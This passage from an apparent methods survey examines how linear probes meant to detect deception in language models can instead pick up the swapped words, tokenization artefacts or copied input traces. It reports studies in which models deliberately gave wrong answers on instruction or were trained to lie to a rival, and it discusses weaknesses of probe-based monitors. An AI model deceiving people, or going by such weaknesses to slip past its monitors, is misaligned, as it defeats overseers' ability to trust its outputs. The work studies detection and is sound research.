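In text-generating models, the recovery means that the token's identity was harder to read with a linear probe of that design in the middle layers, not that the model lost this information and regained it. A token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it, and the earlier tokens contain nothing about the current one beyond what a reader could guess from context. Whatever a late layer holds about the token's identity must therefore have passed through the middle layers at the same position.

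Reading a middle layer, where the token is hardest to identify, may not avoid lexical residue. When Rizwan and colleagues tested paraphrases and near-copies, the layers where the token was least readable were also the ones where shared wording most often outweighed shared meaning. Their tests compared vectors for whole sentences, so the result may not carry over exactly to a probe at a single word. But a token-identity probe's poor performance at some layer is clearly not enough to show that wording has stopped mattering there.

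Both studies measured what a probe can read, which the model may not use. This limitation matters less here because the concern about lexical residue is that a probe can read the swapped word, whether or not the model uses it.

Houghton and colleagues come closest to measuring the size of the word's contribution, because they split up averaged activations instead of testing readability. Excluding context, the combination of word and class made up less than 1% of what remained in the embeddings. The shares of the class and the combination both grew with depth, reaching 4–8% and 10–25% by the last layer. The word still accounted for 66–85% there, at least eight times the share of the class. All their models are small, though, and the class could have a larger share in a model with many more layers.

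### Words that split into several tokens

If the tokenizer splits "deceptive" into "dece" and "ptive" but keeps "honest" whole, the clerk sentences line up like this:

| Position | Negative sentence | Positive sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The | The |
| 2 | clerk | clerk |
| 3 | was | was |
| 4 | honest | dece |
| 5 | about | ptive |
| 6 | the | about |
| 7 | sale | the |
| 8 | . | sale |
| 9 | | . |

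If the researcher subtracts activations at the same position counted from the start, every difference from position 5 onwards compares unrelated tokens. At position 6, the difference is the activation at "about" minus the activation at "the". The shift occurs in every positive sentence and in no negative one, so a probe at position 6 can reach an AUROC of 1.0 by telling "about" from "the", without using anything related to deception. Varying the sentences weakens this shortcut, but function words like these appear in most English sentences.

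Tokenizers often split a word into more than one token. Among the English words Li and Subramani tested, the share split this way was 42% for GPT-2, 39% for Pythia, 36% for Llama 3.1, 17% for Gemma 2 and 7% for BERT. A word list that works for one model can therefore fail for another, so researchers have to check it against each tokenizer.

The simplest remedy is to use only swapped words that are single tokens in the model under study. Houghton and colleagues' words nearly met this condition. Pythia's tokenizer split none of them, and the tokenizer of their other family of models split eight. Tokenizers tend to keep common words whole, so this rule may exclude "fraudulent" and "devious" and leave mostly everyday vocabulary. The probe then gets no training on rarer words.

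Another option is to match the number of tokens. If "deceptive" takes two tokens, a researcher can pair it with a word for honesty that also takes two. Later words then have the same positions in both versions, although the tokens of the swapped words still differ.

When neither is possible, the researcher can align the sentences by word instead of by position and read each swapped word at its last token. Li and Subramani do this, as do Houghton and colleagues. In a model that reads from left to right, the activation at "dece" cannot reflect the "ptive" that follows, so the last token is the first whose activation can reflect the whole word. Li and Subramani describe using the last token as a natural choice that may not be best for every model.

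When "deceptive" is split into "dece" and "ptive" and the probe reads the last token, the embedding term is E("ptive") − E("honest"). But "ptive" could also be the end of "disruptive" or "captive". Information about the whole word enters through the layers, where attention brings "dece" forward and the MLP processes the combination. Low similarity between the probe direction and the embedding of "ptive" would therefore be weak evidence that the probe hadn't learned the word.

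Averaging the embeddings of the pieces does not fully solve this. Li and Subramani tested it with analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to what?", solved by adding and subtracting word vectors. In every model they tried, the right answer ranked much higher with embeddings of whole-word tokens than with averages of the pieces.

Some researchers average the activations over all the tokens in a sentence, but this does not fully avoid the alignment problem. The clerk sentences share seven tokens, counting the full stop. The average divides the total of their activations by eight in the negative sentence and by nine in the positive one. Even if the shared tokens had identical activations in both sentences, their contributions to the two averages would differ by 1/8 − 1/9, or 1/72, of that total. The average therefore partly reflects sentence length, which changes with the label. Averaging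 only over the shared tokens would remove this difference, but it would also leave out the swapped word.

Counting back from the end of the sentence lines up the later words but does not fully undo the shift. In GPT-2, which adds a different vector at each position, "sale" receives the vector for position 7 in one sentence and for position 8 in the other. If the sentences all have the same length and shape, the difference between those two vectors is constant and remains after averaging, as the embedding term does. Varying the sentence length makes the difference less regular, and matching the number of tokens removes it.

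## How the swapped word reaches later tokens

Many researchers avoid the swapped word by reading activations at the last token, which is the same in both sentences. Attention can still carry information about the word to that token. The trace may be too faint for an ordinary probe to detect, yet visible after subtracting one sentence's activations from the other's.

### Why the embedding term vanishes at the last token

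Both clerk sentences end in a full stop. The activation there after L layers is E(".") + c₁ + … + c_L, so the activation difference is

d = [c₁⁺ − c₁⁻] + … + [c_L⁺ − c_L⁻]

The period has the same embedding, E("."), in both sentences, so the difference at the period is exactly zero before the first layer. In GPT-2, this also requires the two swapped words to have the same number of tokens, because GPT-2 adds position vectors to the embeddings.

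The first difference at the full stop must come from attention, because an MLP works on one position at a time and gives identical outputs for identical inputs. The MLPs can then enlarge or reshape that difference.

Each attention step consists of several heads, which read the earlier positions with different weights. Leaving out normalisation, one head adds

Σ αⱼ M hⱼ

to the activation at the full stop. Here αⱼ is the weight the head gives position j, and the weights add up to 1. M is a fixed matrix, the product of the head's output and value matrices, and it determines what information the head can pass on. In the first layer, hⱼ is a token embedding. If the head gives the swapped word the same weight α in both sentences, its contribution to the difference is

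α M [E(w⁺) − E(w⁻)]

The embedding term reappears in altered form. It is the same vector in every sentence with the same α, so averaging over more sentences doesn't remove it. M also changes its direction, so a probe direction at the full stop can depend entirely on the swapped word and still look unlike the difference between the two embeddings.

The attention weights may differ too. If a head gives "deceptive" a weight of 0.3 and "honest" a weight of 0.1, it has 0.7 left for the other tokens in one sentence and 0.9 in the other. It then passes on different amounts of "clerk" and "sale", although those words are identical in both sentences.

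In later layers, information about the word can also reach a later token through the tokens in between. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, describes previous-token heads, which write each token's information to the next position. In the sequence A B C A B, such a head writes information about B to the position of C. A later head at the second B can then attend to C and predict that it comes next. In the clerk sentence, a previous-token head could write information about "deceptive" into the activation at "about", and a later head at the full stop could read it from there.

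*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that different prompts almost always lead to different activations at the last token, even after training, so swapping one word almost always leaves some difference there. The proof does not imply that the difference is large or that a linear probe can find it.

The last token is still worth reading because the model may collect the sentence's meaning there. Tigges and colleagues found that sentiment gathers at commas, full stops and some nouns with no emotional content of their own. When no irrelevant text followed an emotional phrase, the full stops after it had 0.29 times as much effect on the model's output as the phrase did. With 22 irrelevant tokens after the phrase, they had 1.15 times as much. So the difference at a full stop can contain the intended property as well as the swapped word, and both reach it in the same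 way.

### Copying a word and copying its meaning

Some attention heads copy exact tokens, and others copy what a word means. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) studied both kinds in four models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. They started from induction heads, which help a model repeat earlier text. If "waxwing" consists of the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing", and another "w" appears later, an induction head attends to the earlier "ax" and raises the probability that "ax" comes next.

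To find heads that copy single tokens, they built prompts in which a string of random tokens appears twice, with the second copy cut short. They then replaced the first copy with other random tokens, so that the model had nothing to repeat. Finally, they inserted one head's output from the intact prompt into the model's run on the altered prompt and measured how much the probability of the correct next token rose.

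To find heads that copy whole words, they ended the repeated string with a multi-token name or phrase and measured the probability of its second token, one step later. A head that raises this probability likely carries information about the whole phrase.

The two rankings of heads overlapped little. Token-copying heads mostly attended to the next token to be copied, and concept-copying heads mostly attended to the end of the word, where the model has processed all of it. When Feucht and colleagues disabled the token-copying heads in Llama-2-7b by replacing their outputs with averages, the model could no longer copy nonsense but could still translate words and give synonyms. Disabling the concept-copying heads damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms but left exact copying intact. With 32 token-copying heads disabled, the model paraphrased a sentence it would otherwise have repeated word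 for word.

The concept-copying heads also work across languages. Feucht and colleagues took these heads' outputs from a prompt for translating "child" from Spanish into Italian and inserted them into a prompt for translating another word from Japanese into Chinese. The model then produced the Chinese word for "child".

In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) used the matrices M of these heads to separate the two kinds of information within an activation. They multiplied activations by the sum of the matrices of the top 80 concept-copying heads in Llama-2-7b. Analogies such as Athens − Greece + China = Beijing then came out right 80% of the time, compared with 47% for the original activations. The matrices of the token-copying heads worked better for changes in spelling, such as "code" to "coding". Attention can therefore carry meaning and written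 form at least partly separately.

The distinction between token copies and concept copies is a poor match for the distinction between lexical residue and the intended property. A token copy of "deceptive" at the full stop would be almost pure residue. A concept copy would contain deception but also blame, which belongs to the shared residue. It might also be much the same in "The clerk was not deceptive", because the head copies the word's meaning, not the sentence's claim.

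The evidence on heads also applies only partly to one-word pairs. Feucht and colleagues tested the heads on copying tasks, while the clerk sentence contains nothing for an induction head to repeat. Some heads contributed to both routes, and in Pythia, disabling the token-copying heads gave less clear results. The two routes were also harder to separate for single-token words, which are the easiest swapped words to align.

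### A digit that pairs reveal and single prompts hide

In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, a single-author preprint, Merin (2026) used arithmetic questions to test directly whether a changed token leaves a trace at a later, unchanged token. Researchers often probe a model's activations just before it answers a question, and take a successful probe as evidence that the model has computed some intermediate value. Merin asked whether such a probe might be picking up the numbers in the question instead.

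Merin took school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset and made families of ten prompts that differed only in the last digit of one multi-digit number. There were 137 families, from 77 questions. Each prompt ended in "Answer:", and the probe read the activation at the last token. That token was the same in every prompt, so any difference between the ten activations within a family came from the digit.

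Merin compared two probes, both logistic regressions that predicted the digit on questions unlike those in training. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.10. The standard probe used the activations from one prompt at a time. The minimal-pair probe used the same activations after Merin subtracted each family's average, which removes what the family's ten prompts share. Two of the models were ordinary Qwen2.5 models. The other two, called Ouro, run the same layers up to four times.

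| Model | Minimal-pair probe | Standard probe | Best single-prompt probe with more questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 0.92–0.97 | 0.15–0.23 | 0.36 (5,249 questions) |
| Ouro-2.6B | 0.79 on average | 0.14–0.17 | 0.31 (45,249 questions) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.88 on average | 0.12–0.14 | 0.19 (5,249 questions) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.85 on average | 0.13–0.27 | 0.52 (45,249 questions) |

Each range is across layers or, for Ouro, across passes through the layers. The last column uses a separate set of 1,000 test questions, on which minimal pairs scored 0.79 to 0.96. Even the 0.52 comes from the last layer of one model, whose other layers reached at most 0.29.

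More training questions might narrow the gap further. The last doubling of the training data added less than 0.01 on the GSM8K test questions but still added 0.014 to 0.018 on questions from the collection that supplied most of the extra data. Merin therefore claims only that the digit is present and hard to read from single prompts at these data sizes.

In Ouro-1.4B, the standard probe read the digit perfectly at the digit's own token, about half the time one token later, and no better than chance from three tokens on. A researcher relying on that probe would conclude that the digit was gone by the end of the question.

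Merin then added an irrelevant sentence to the questions, such as one about a nearby park with 43 red benches, and varied either the number or the colour. In Ouro-1.4B, the minimal-pair probe read the irrelevant number at 0.96–1.00 and the colour word at 0.99–1.00. Changing the irrelevant number altered the first token of the model's answer in at most 2.6% of families, so the probe was reading a copy of the input rather than an early version of the answer.

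The trace was similar across questions. A probe trained on numbers needed to solve the problem also scored 0.78–0.97 on irrelevant numbers. Merin notes that copying would produce this, since a head that copies a token writes roughly the same vector in any context. The contribution α M [E(w⁺) − E(w⁻)] also stays roughly the same across contexts.

The digit is hard to read from the last token's activation because its effect there is small compared with the variation between questions. Changing the digit produced only 5–7% as much variance as changing the question did. Subtracting the family average removes the variation between questions and leaves the digit's effect.

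In a related experiment, swapping the digit for one of ten random words left a much larger trace. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the standard probe then identified the word 24–74% of the time, compared with 12–14% for the digit. Random noise of about the same size, added to the digit's embedding, barely reached the last token. Which token is present evidently matters more than how far its embedding moves. Merin does not establish which mechanism carries the token's identity forward.

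Merin fixed the analysis in advance for most of these studies, but not for the first experiments in Ouro-1.4B, including those with the colour word. Results from a second, larger set of models make the main finding more credible, but all the evidence comes from four models tested on maths questions.

### The copy ceiling

If copies of the input reach the last token, a probe for a computed value can succeed by using them. Merin's copy ceiling is the accuracy a probe could reach using only those copies.

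Suppose a problem contains digits a and b, and the probe is meant to detect a function of both, such as the remainder when a + b is divided by 5. If the activation holds only separate copies, f(a) + g(b), the probe's score is w·f(a) + w·g(b), the sum of a number that depends only on a and a number that depends only on b.

A one-hot code represents a digit as a list of ten entries, with a 1 in the digit's place and 0 elsewhere. A linear probe trained on the one-hot codes of a and b learns one number for each value of a and one for each value of b, and adds them, so it can do anything that a probe on f(a) + g(b) can do. Its accuracy is the copy ceiling, and a probe on activations that exceeds this ceiling must be using some combination of the digits.

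The clerk sentences have a copy ceiling of 1.0 because the swapped word is the only input that varies with the label, and a one-hot code for "honest" and "deceptive" predicts the label perfectly. A perfect probe score at the full stop is therefore no more evidence of a deception representation than a perfect score at the word itself.

The ceiling falls if the sentences also vary in whether they contain "not", since a fixed score per word cannot handle negation.

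A probe that beats the copy ceiling is only weak evidence that the model has computed the value being probed. Merin retested a claim by Kudo and colleagues that models work out sub-answers only while writing their reasoning. The test problems had a sub-answer b, the sum or difference of two digits, and an answer a that depended on b. In Qwen2.5-7B, probes beat the copy ceiling by 0.12 to 0.38 at the positions Merin tested, even before the model had written any reasoning. But a model could mix the digits in a generic way that makes many combinations readable, including ones it never needs.

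To check for this, Merin compared problems that differ only in whether they call for a sum or a difference. If the activations contain the sub-answer, the sum should be easier to read in the first case and the difference in the second. An early version used probe accuracy and failed on a case where the model was certainly about to write the sub-answer. Merin replaced it with a measure of how much variance each candidate explains, and set the pass mark using 420 simulated datasets that contained mixing but no sub-answer. On the Kudo problems, the revised check was inconclusive at every position.

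### An intervention with the copy projected out

A probe can also pick up a value that the model never uses. Merin tested whether the model used such a value with a clamp, which replaces part of one problem's activation with the corresponding part from a partner problem. If the replaced part holds the sub-answer and the model relies on it, the model should write the partner's sub-answer.

Directions fitted to the sub-answer can overlap with those of a copied digit. Replacing the part of the activation along the sub-answer's directions then also replaces some of the digit, and the model may recompute everything from the new digit. Projecting the copied digit's directions out of the sub-answer's directions removes the overlap. For example, if the sub-answer's direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the copied digit lies along (1, 0), the projection leaves (0, 0.8).

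The clamp moved the written sub-answer to the partner's in 30% of pairs with the copy left in, but in only 2% with the copy projected out. Replacing only the copied digit's directions moved it to the partner's in 96% of pairs. The 30% figure alone would have suggested that the model had computed the sub-answer early.

The projection kept 75–85% of the sub-answer's directions, so it had not simply removed everything. The clamp also worked as expected one token before the model wrote the sub-answer, where the version with the copy projected out moved the sub-answer in 61% of pairs, compared with none for a random set of directions. In a version of the task where the model answers without written reasoning, the projection kept only 35–54% of the directions, and Merin treats the negative result there as uninformative.

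The 30% and 2% figures come from the second digit's token, where we expect a strong copy. They show that a direction fitted to a computed value can work through a copied input, but not that a faint trace at an unchanged later token steers the model.

Other results in the preprint suggest that such traces often have no effect. When Merin asked Qwen2.5-7B for the capital of a given city's country, probes could read the country at the last token with scores of 0.92–1.00 from layer 12 on. Replacing the entire activation at that token did not change the answer through layer 20, while replacing it at the city's token usually did. A probe can therefore accurately detect information at the last token that the model does not use there.

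The projection has no direct equivalent for one-word pairs. A researcher could estimate the copy of each swapped word by averaging the activations at the full stop over all sentences that contain it. But the difference of means is a combination of those averages, so projecting out the differences between them would remove it entirely. Merin could separate the copy from the sub-answer because a single digit doesn't determine the sub-answer, whereas "deceptive" always determines the label.

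### From digits to deception

Merin varied digits, colours and random words but never tested a property such as honesty, so applying these results to probes for deception is an inference. The inference is small for the claim that a trace exists. The colour word was an ordinary word in a sentence unrelated to the task, and it was still readable at a later token. "Deceptive" is central to its sentence, so there is no obvious reason for it to leave a weaker trace.

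Reading the last token therefore doesn't remove lexical residue, and neither does reading only the text after an instruction, as Bajwa and Poesio did.

A difference of means is also well suited to finding a faint trace, since it subtracts paired activations as Merin's probe subtracts a family average. One-word pairs have two members, while Merin's families have ten, but two may be enough. When Merin subtracted only one other version of the question, the probe still read the digit at 0.65–0.90 across the four models, compared with 0.79–0.96 for the full family.

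Suppose the swapped word raises the probe's score by 1, and the rest of the sentence shifts the scores of both members of a pair equally, with a standard deviation of 3 across pairs. The positive member outscores its partner in every pair, but the AUROC, which also compares sentences from different pairs, is about 0.59. If all the sentences are close variants of the one about the clerk and the standard deviation is 0.2, the AUROC is almost 1.0.

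In Merin's results, the standard probe read the digits at 0.96–1.00 on bare additions, which differ only in their numbers. On varied questions, a decoder built from the family-subtracted digit averages and applied to single prompts scored only 0.12–0.26, although those averages came from the same contrast that made the digit readable. So a direction fitted on pairs can depend on a trace that is hard to detect in any one sentence, and good results on a narrow set of templates may not carry over to ordinary text.

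A weak trace would do limited damage to a monitor because the rest of the text would outweigh it. The probe would then detect both the word and deception poorly. But whole words may leave stronger traces than digits. In the final layer of one Qwen model, the standard probe read the irrelevant colour word from single prompts at 0.62–0.70, but the digit at only 0.15–0.18. A probe trained on "honest" and "deceptive" might therefore respond to the word itself even in varied text.

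The digit experiments do not measure how much the property itself contributes at the last token. Merin's subtraction can show that information that changes with the swapped word has reached the full stop, but the score would be equally high whether that information was the word "deceptive" or the idea that the clerk deceived someone.

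## Varying the swapped words

Using many word pairs instead of one is an easy way to reduce lexical residue, because the peculiarities of each pair partly average out. How well this works depends on which words the researcher picks.

### The case for averaging

With the single pair honest/deceptive, the difference of means settles on p + s + r(1), and no number of sentences separates the three parts. With K word pairs, it becomes p + s + (1/K) Σ r(k). Averaging brings it close to p if four premises hold:

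- The property adds the same vector p whichever word pair expresses it.
- The word-specific residues average to zero over the pool of words the researcher draws on.
- The residues are independent of one another.
- The shared residue s is small enough to ignore.

Let ρ be the typical length of r(k). As with sentence noise, the average of K independent residues has a length of about ρ/√K and is almost perpendicular to p, which gives

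cosine with p = |p| / √(|p|² + ρ²/K)

Suppose |p| = 1 and ρ = 3, so that each word pair contributes three times as much as the property. The cosine is then 0.32 with one pair, 0.71 with 9 pairs and 0.96 with 100. The number of pairs K needed for a cosine of c is (ρ/|p|)² × c²/(1 − c²). A cosine of 0.9 would take 39 pairs here, and it may be hard to find that many for calling a clerk honest or dishonest.

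A researcher can estimate ρ by averaging over sentences for each word pair separately and comparing the resulting vectors. Any two of these vectors share p + s and differ in their residues, so their typical cosine is about |p + s|² / (|p + s|² + ρ²). A typical cosine of 0.1 means the residues are three times as long as p + s.

### Where the premises fail

"Deceptive", "deceitful" and "deceiving" share a root and appear in similar contexts, so their residues probably point in similar directions, and averaging over ten such words would remove less residue than the formula predicts. If any two residues have a cosine of c, the squared length of their average is ρ²(c + (1 − c)/K), which never falls below cρ² however many pairs the researcher adds.

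An easy way to make this mistake is to keep one word fixed, as in honest/deceptive, honest/lying and honest/fraudulent. Every difference then includes whatever is peculiar to "honest". If "honest" and its partner contribute equally to each residue, c is 0.5.

*AutoLexSteer* uses this design. To steer a model towards a target word such as BANK, it averages the difference vectors from five source words. For three target words, the cosines between the individual vectors were around 0.3 to 0.4. We can't tell from these figures whether the source words were independent, because two differences that share a target have a cosine of 0.5 even when the words are unrelated and their activation vectors have the same length.

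Shared residue does not shrink. The table adds each problem separately to the example with |p| = 1 and ρ = 3, assuming s is perpendicular to p.

| Word pairs | Independent residues, no shared residue | Every pair reuses "honest" | Shared residue of length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| 9 | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

In the last two columns, most of the effort of going from 9 pairs to 100 is wasted. Whether residue is shared or word-specific also depends on the list. What variants of "deceive" have in common is shared residue if the list contains only those variants, but word-specific residue if the list also includes "crooked" and "fake".

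The assumption that p is constant can also fail. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) built directions for 1,036 concepts and found they had to specify an opposite for each one, because contrasting the same concept with different opposites can yield different directions. Honest/lying contrasts true statements with false ones, while honest/evasive contrasts a straight answer with no answer. Averaging the two directions gives a blend, which may be what the researcher wants but is not the p of either pair.

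### A stable direction can be stably wrong

Scherbakov and colleagues also measured how quickly an average stabilizes as stories are added. For each concept, they had a language model write 1,000 stories expressing the concept and 1,000 matched stories expressing its opposite, then took the difference of means. Two directions built from separate sets of 8 stories per side had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47, depending on the model. With 128 stories per side, the cosine was 0.91 to 0.93.

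This is what we would expect if the noise in each story were independent. If the part common to all stories has length 1 and each story adds independent noise of squared length ν², the cosine between two separate averages of n stories is 1/(1 + ν²/n). The result for 8 stories implies a ν² between 9 and 12.5, and the formula then gives 0.91 to 0.93 for 128 stories. For 500 stories it gives about 0.98, slightly below the 0.994 to 0.995 that Scherbakov and colleagues found between the two halves of their full set.

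Each story is worded differently, so averaging over stories averages over words as well as settings. One-word pairs lack that variety. If every sentence used the pair honest/deceptive, the directions computed from two halves of the data would agree just as closely, but both would still contain all of r(1). Agreement between halves shows that the researcher has enough sentences, but it is no evidence about whether the direction depends on the words chosen.

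Good performance also doesn't show that one direction is the right one. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis, Joschka Braun used seven types of prompt to build steering vectors for the same behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat. The prompt types gave clearly different directions, but the vectors steered the model about equally well on average.

### Choosing the words

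A good word list varies everything about the words except the property being probed. The researcher can match a feature such as frequency, register, spelling or blame within each pair, so that it contributes nothing to the difference, or reverse it in some pairs, so that it cancels across the list.

Frequency and register are the easiest properties to match within a pair. "Mendacious" and "veracious" are both rare and formal, and "crooked" and "straight" are both common and informal. Word counts from a large corpus can settle doubtful cases. A probe trained on pairs from only one register would still be tied to that register, so the list should include both kinds of pair.

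Many English words for dishonesty are words for honesty with a negative prefix, such as dishonest, untruthful and insincere. A probe trained on these could learn to detect the prefix, or negativity in general, and would then also respond to "unhappy" and "incomplete". Pairs such as unfeigned/feigned and undisguised/disguised help offset this because they put the prefix on the honest side. If a fraction f of the pairs carry a feature in the usual direction and the rest carry an equal amount in reverse, a fraction 2f − 1 of the feature remains in the average over pairs. Half of it remains when three quarters of the pairs are in the usual direction, and none remains when the split is even.

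Blame is harder to balance because English has few words that praise deceit. "Crafty" and "wily" are almost admiring, and "blunt" and "tactless" criticise candour, so blunt/crafty partly reverses the blame. Discreet/indiscreet reverses it more fully, but "discreet" means keeping quiet, which is different from deceiving. So a list that perfectly balances blame may no longer be about deception. The researcher eventually has to accept part of s or describe deception in whole sentences that contain no word for it.

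Changing the language varies every word at once. Scherbakov and colleagues wrote their stories in English, Mandarin, Russian, Spanish and German. When they left one language out of training and tested on it, the median AUROC was 0.997 to 0.999. A probe that depended on English spelling could not do that, but one that depended on blame could, since people disapprove of lying in all five languages.

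Both examples can also include both words. In one format, Scherbakov and colleagues introduced each story with a line naming the concept and its opposite. The line is the same in both examples, so it cancels in the difference, leaving the story to express the property. In Qwen3-8B, the resulting directions had an average cosine of 0.97 with those from the bare stories, so naming the concepts had little effect on the directions. This works because the rest of the story differs, whereas a one-word pair differs only in the swapped word.

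### Hundreds of statements, one pair of instructions

Many deception probes have a less obvious form of the K = 1 problem. They follow a recipe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues that resembles Bajwa and Poesio's setup. The researcher inserts a true statement after an honest or a deceptive instruction, as if the model had written the statement, and trains the probe to predict from the statement's activations which instruction came first.

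Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, trained such a probe on 306 pairs. The statements cover many facts, but every pair uses the same two instructions, one with "honest" where the other has "dishonest". In the notation above, K is 1 and the number of sentences is 306.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, varied the instructions on a larger scale. They used 23 instruction pairs based on a taxonomy of deception, 16 for types such as white lies, bluffing and forgery and 7 as controls for non-deceptive behaviour such as joking. Another 34 pairs expressed the general contrast between honesty and dishonesty in different ways. They also varied the set of training statements, the layer and the tokens read. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B and scored every probe on 50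 held-out examples from each of three deception datasets.

They then ran an analysis of variance, which measures how much of the variance in scores is explained by the choice of instruction pair and how much by the choice of statement set. Suppose there were only two instruction pairs and two statement sets. One instruction pair scores 0.9 and 0.8 on the two sets, and the other scores 0.6 and 0.5. The instruction pairs' averages are 0.85 and 0.55, while the statement sets' averages are 0.75 and 0.65. The instruction pair then explains 90% of the variance and the statement set 10%.

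| Choice | Share of variance, Gemma 2 9B | Share of variance, Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Training statements | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens read | 0.6% | 0.3% |

Most of the remaining variance in Gemma, 23.6%, is unexplained.

On ten deception datasets, the default honest/deceptive pair had a mean AUC of 0.689. The single pair that did best on the validation examples raised this to 0.721, and choosing the best taxonomy pair separately for each dataset raised it to 0.797. The last figure overestimates performance on new data, because Natarajan and colleagues chose each pair on the same data they scored it on. When they chose the best of the 16 deception probes on half of a dataset, it was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance, so the differences between pairs are partly real and partly luck.

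### Intent or wording

Natarajan and colleagues conclude that their probes capture the intent to deceive and not superficial features of the content. They reason that changing the facts, for example from whales to historical dates, does not change the intent and hardly affects performance, while changing the instructions changes the type of intent and greatly affects performance.

The first half of this argument is sound. If the topic of the statements matters so little, the probes are probably not detecting whales. The second half does not follow, because a new instruction pair brings new words as well as a new intent. In the taxonomy, the white-lie instructions mention pleasantness and sparing feelings, and the counterfeit instructions mention fake sources. The analysis treats each instruction pair as a single choice, so it cannot divide the 70.6% between what the instructions ask for and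 how they phrase it. Large word-specific residues would produce the same result, because each pair would give its own direction.

The 34 general pairs were a chance to check whether the probes respond to wording or intent, because they keep the intent roughly constant while the phrasing changes. A wide spread in scores among them would point to wording, and a narrow spread to intent. An even better design would use, say, five phrasings for each of the 16 types, so that each probe's score could be split into an effect of the type and an effect of the phrasing within the type.

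Even a narrow spread among the 34 instruction pairs would be hard to interpret, because their wording is so similar. In more than 20 of them, the dishonest instruction adds "dis-", "in-" or "un-" to a word from the honest one, as in "Provide accurate information" and "Provide inaccurate information". The pairs also reuse the same few stems, and several share a template. They are far from independent, and averaging over them would not remove the residue of the shared negative prefix.

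Natarajan and colleagues have better evidence for intent than the analysis of variance. They generated new test sets for the 16 types, worded differently from the training instructions. On its own type's test set, a probe beat the default probe in 12 of 16 cases and ranked in the top three in 8, compared with 3 expected by chance. Six of the probes, including those for evasion, forgery and white lies, also gave highly correlated scores although their instructions share few words. The probes evidently detect something beyond single words. It could still be a property that all instructions to deceive share, such as asking for behaviour the model normally avoids. The default probe's false alarms on fiction also suggest that that probe detects something broader than deception.

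To test their one-pair probe, Panfilov and colleagues gave models school maths problems rewritten around harmful topics and told the models to answer deceptively. Sometimes a model ignored this instruction and solved the problem, and sometimes it gave a wrong answer to a problem it could solve. Because the instruction was the same in every example, its wording could not separate the two groups. At its best layer, the probe separated them in QwQ-32B with an F1 score of 96%. F1 combines the share of flagged answers that were deceptive with the share of deceptive answers that were flagged. The scores were 73% and 80% in two other 32-billion-parameter models, but only 8% and 14% in Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

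This is good evidence that the probe responds to more than the instruction, but it doesn't rule out that the probe also responds to words elsewhere in the text. The probe was applied to the model's written reasoning as well as its answer, and GPT-5 matched the probe on QwQ-32B using only the text. Panfilov and colleagues think GPT-5 did well because the models stated their intention to deceive in their reasoning. If so, the probe may also have responded to words such as "fake" in that reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues also report that probes gave no meaningful signal in models whose written reasoning was unfaithful, which fits this explanation but also fits others.

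They also steered QwQ-32B with the probe direction, and could lower its rate of deceptive wrong answers to 5% or raise it to 96%. This shows that the direction influences whether the model deceives. But a direction that partly encodes the word "dishonest" might have the same effect, since a model that behaves as if it had just read that word could well become less honest.

Wording matters much less when it does not change with the label. *Did you lie?* (2026) evaluates a detector that reads the activation at the model's yes-or-no reply to a follow-up question about its answer. Median balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on lies and on honest answers, was 0.82 when the question was whether the model had lied, 0.79 when it was whether the model had been honest, and 0.79 when it was whether the answer was truthful. Each question is worded the same after a lie as after an honest answer,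 so a probe cannot use its words to distinguish the two, whereas in an instruction pair it can use the swapped word.

### Labels that always agree

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Dylan Jayabahu describes the general problem by calling two candidate explanations of a probe perfectly aliased if they assign the same label to every training example. The study uses a game in which a model sees a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally and give the opposite answer to a rival. If a researcher trains a probe only on ally conversations, the labels are the same whether the probe is meant to detect the true bit or the answer the game calls for, because the two differ only in conversations with rivals.

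In conversations with the rival, the truth and the prescribed answer are exact opposites, so a probe's AUROCs for the two must add up to 1. Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it lied to the rival every time. At the final layer, probes trained on ally conversations had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the truth in rival conversations. This does not show that the model had hidden the truth, because probes trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. Those probes had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. The prompt also states the bit, so they may have read a copy of it.

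One-word pairs are aliased in the same way, and adding word pairs only replaces the single word with a list.

Instruction pairs have a further ambiguity, between "the instruction asked for deception" and "the model lied". When half the examples come from each instruction and the deceptive one calls for a lie, these labels agree at the rate

½ [(1 − lying rate under the honest instruction) + lying rate under the deceptive instruction]

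In the game, Llama 3.1 8B lied 11.8% of the time under the honest instruction and 68.8% under the deceptive one, so labels based on the instruction matched labels based on its behavior 78.5% of the time. Gemma 2 9B always followed both instructions, so the two sets of labels were identical.

When statements are inserted, as in Natarajan and colleagues' recipe, the model does not generate them. The same statement follows both instructions, so the label does not depend on whether the statement is false. If "intent" means that the model was instructed to lie, it matches the instruction label by definition. High accuracy on such data therefore cannot show that a probe has found an intention in the model.

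Jayabahu also points out that the 70.6% describes variance between trained probes, not variance in how a model represents deception, because the test examples stayed fixed while the training instructions changed. The two can differ greatly. Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B 14 variants of an instruction to deceive rivals. Probes retrained for each variant scored between 0.080 and 1.000 for the truth, while a single fixed probe trained on another variant scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all of them.

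### Five wordings of one instruction

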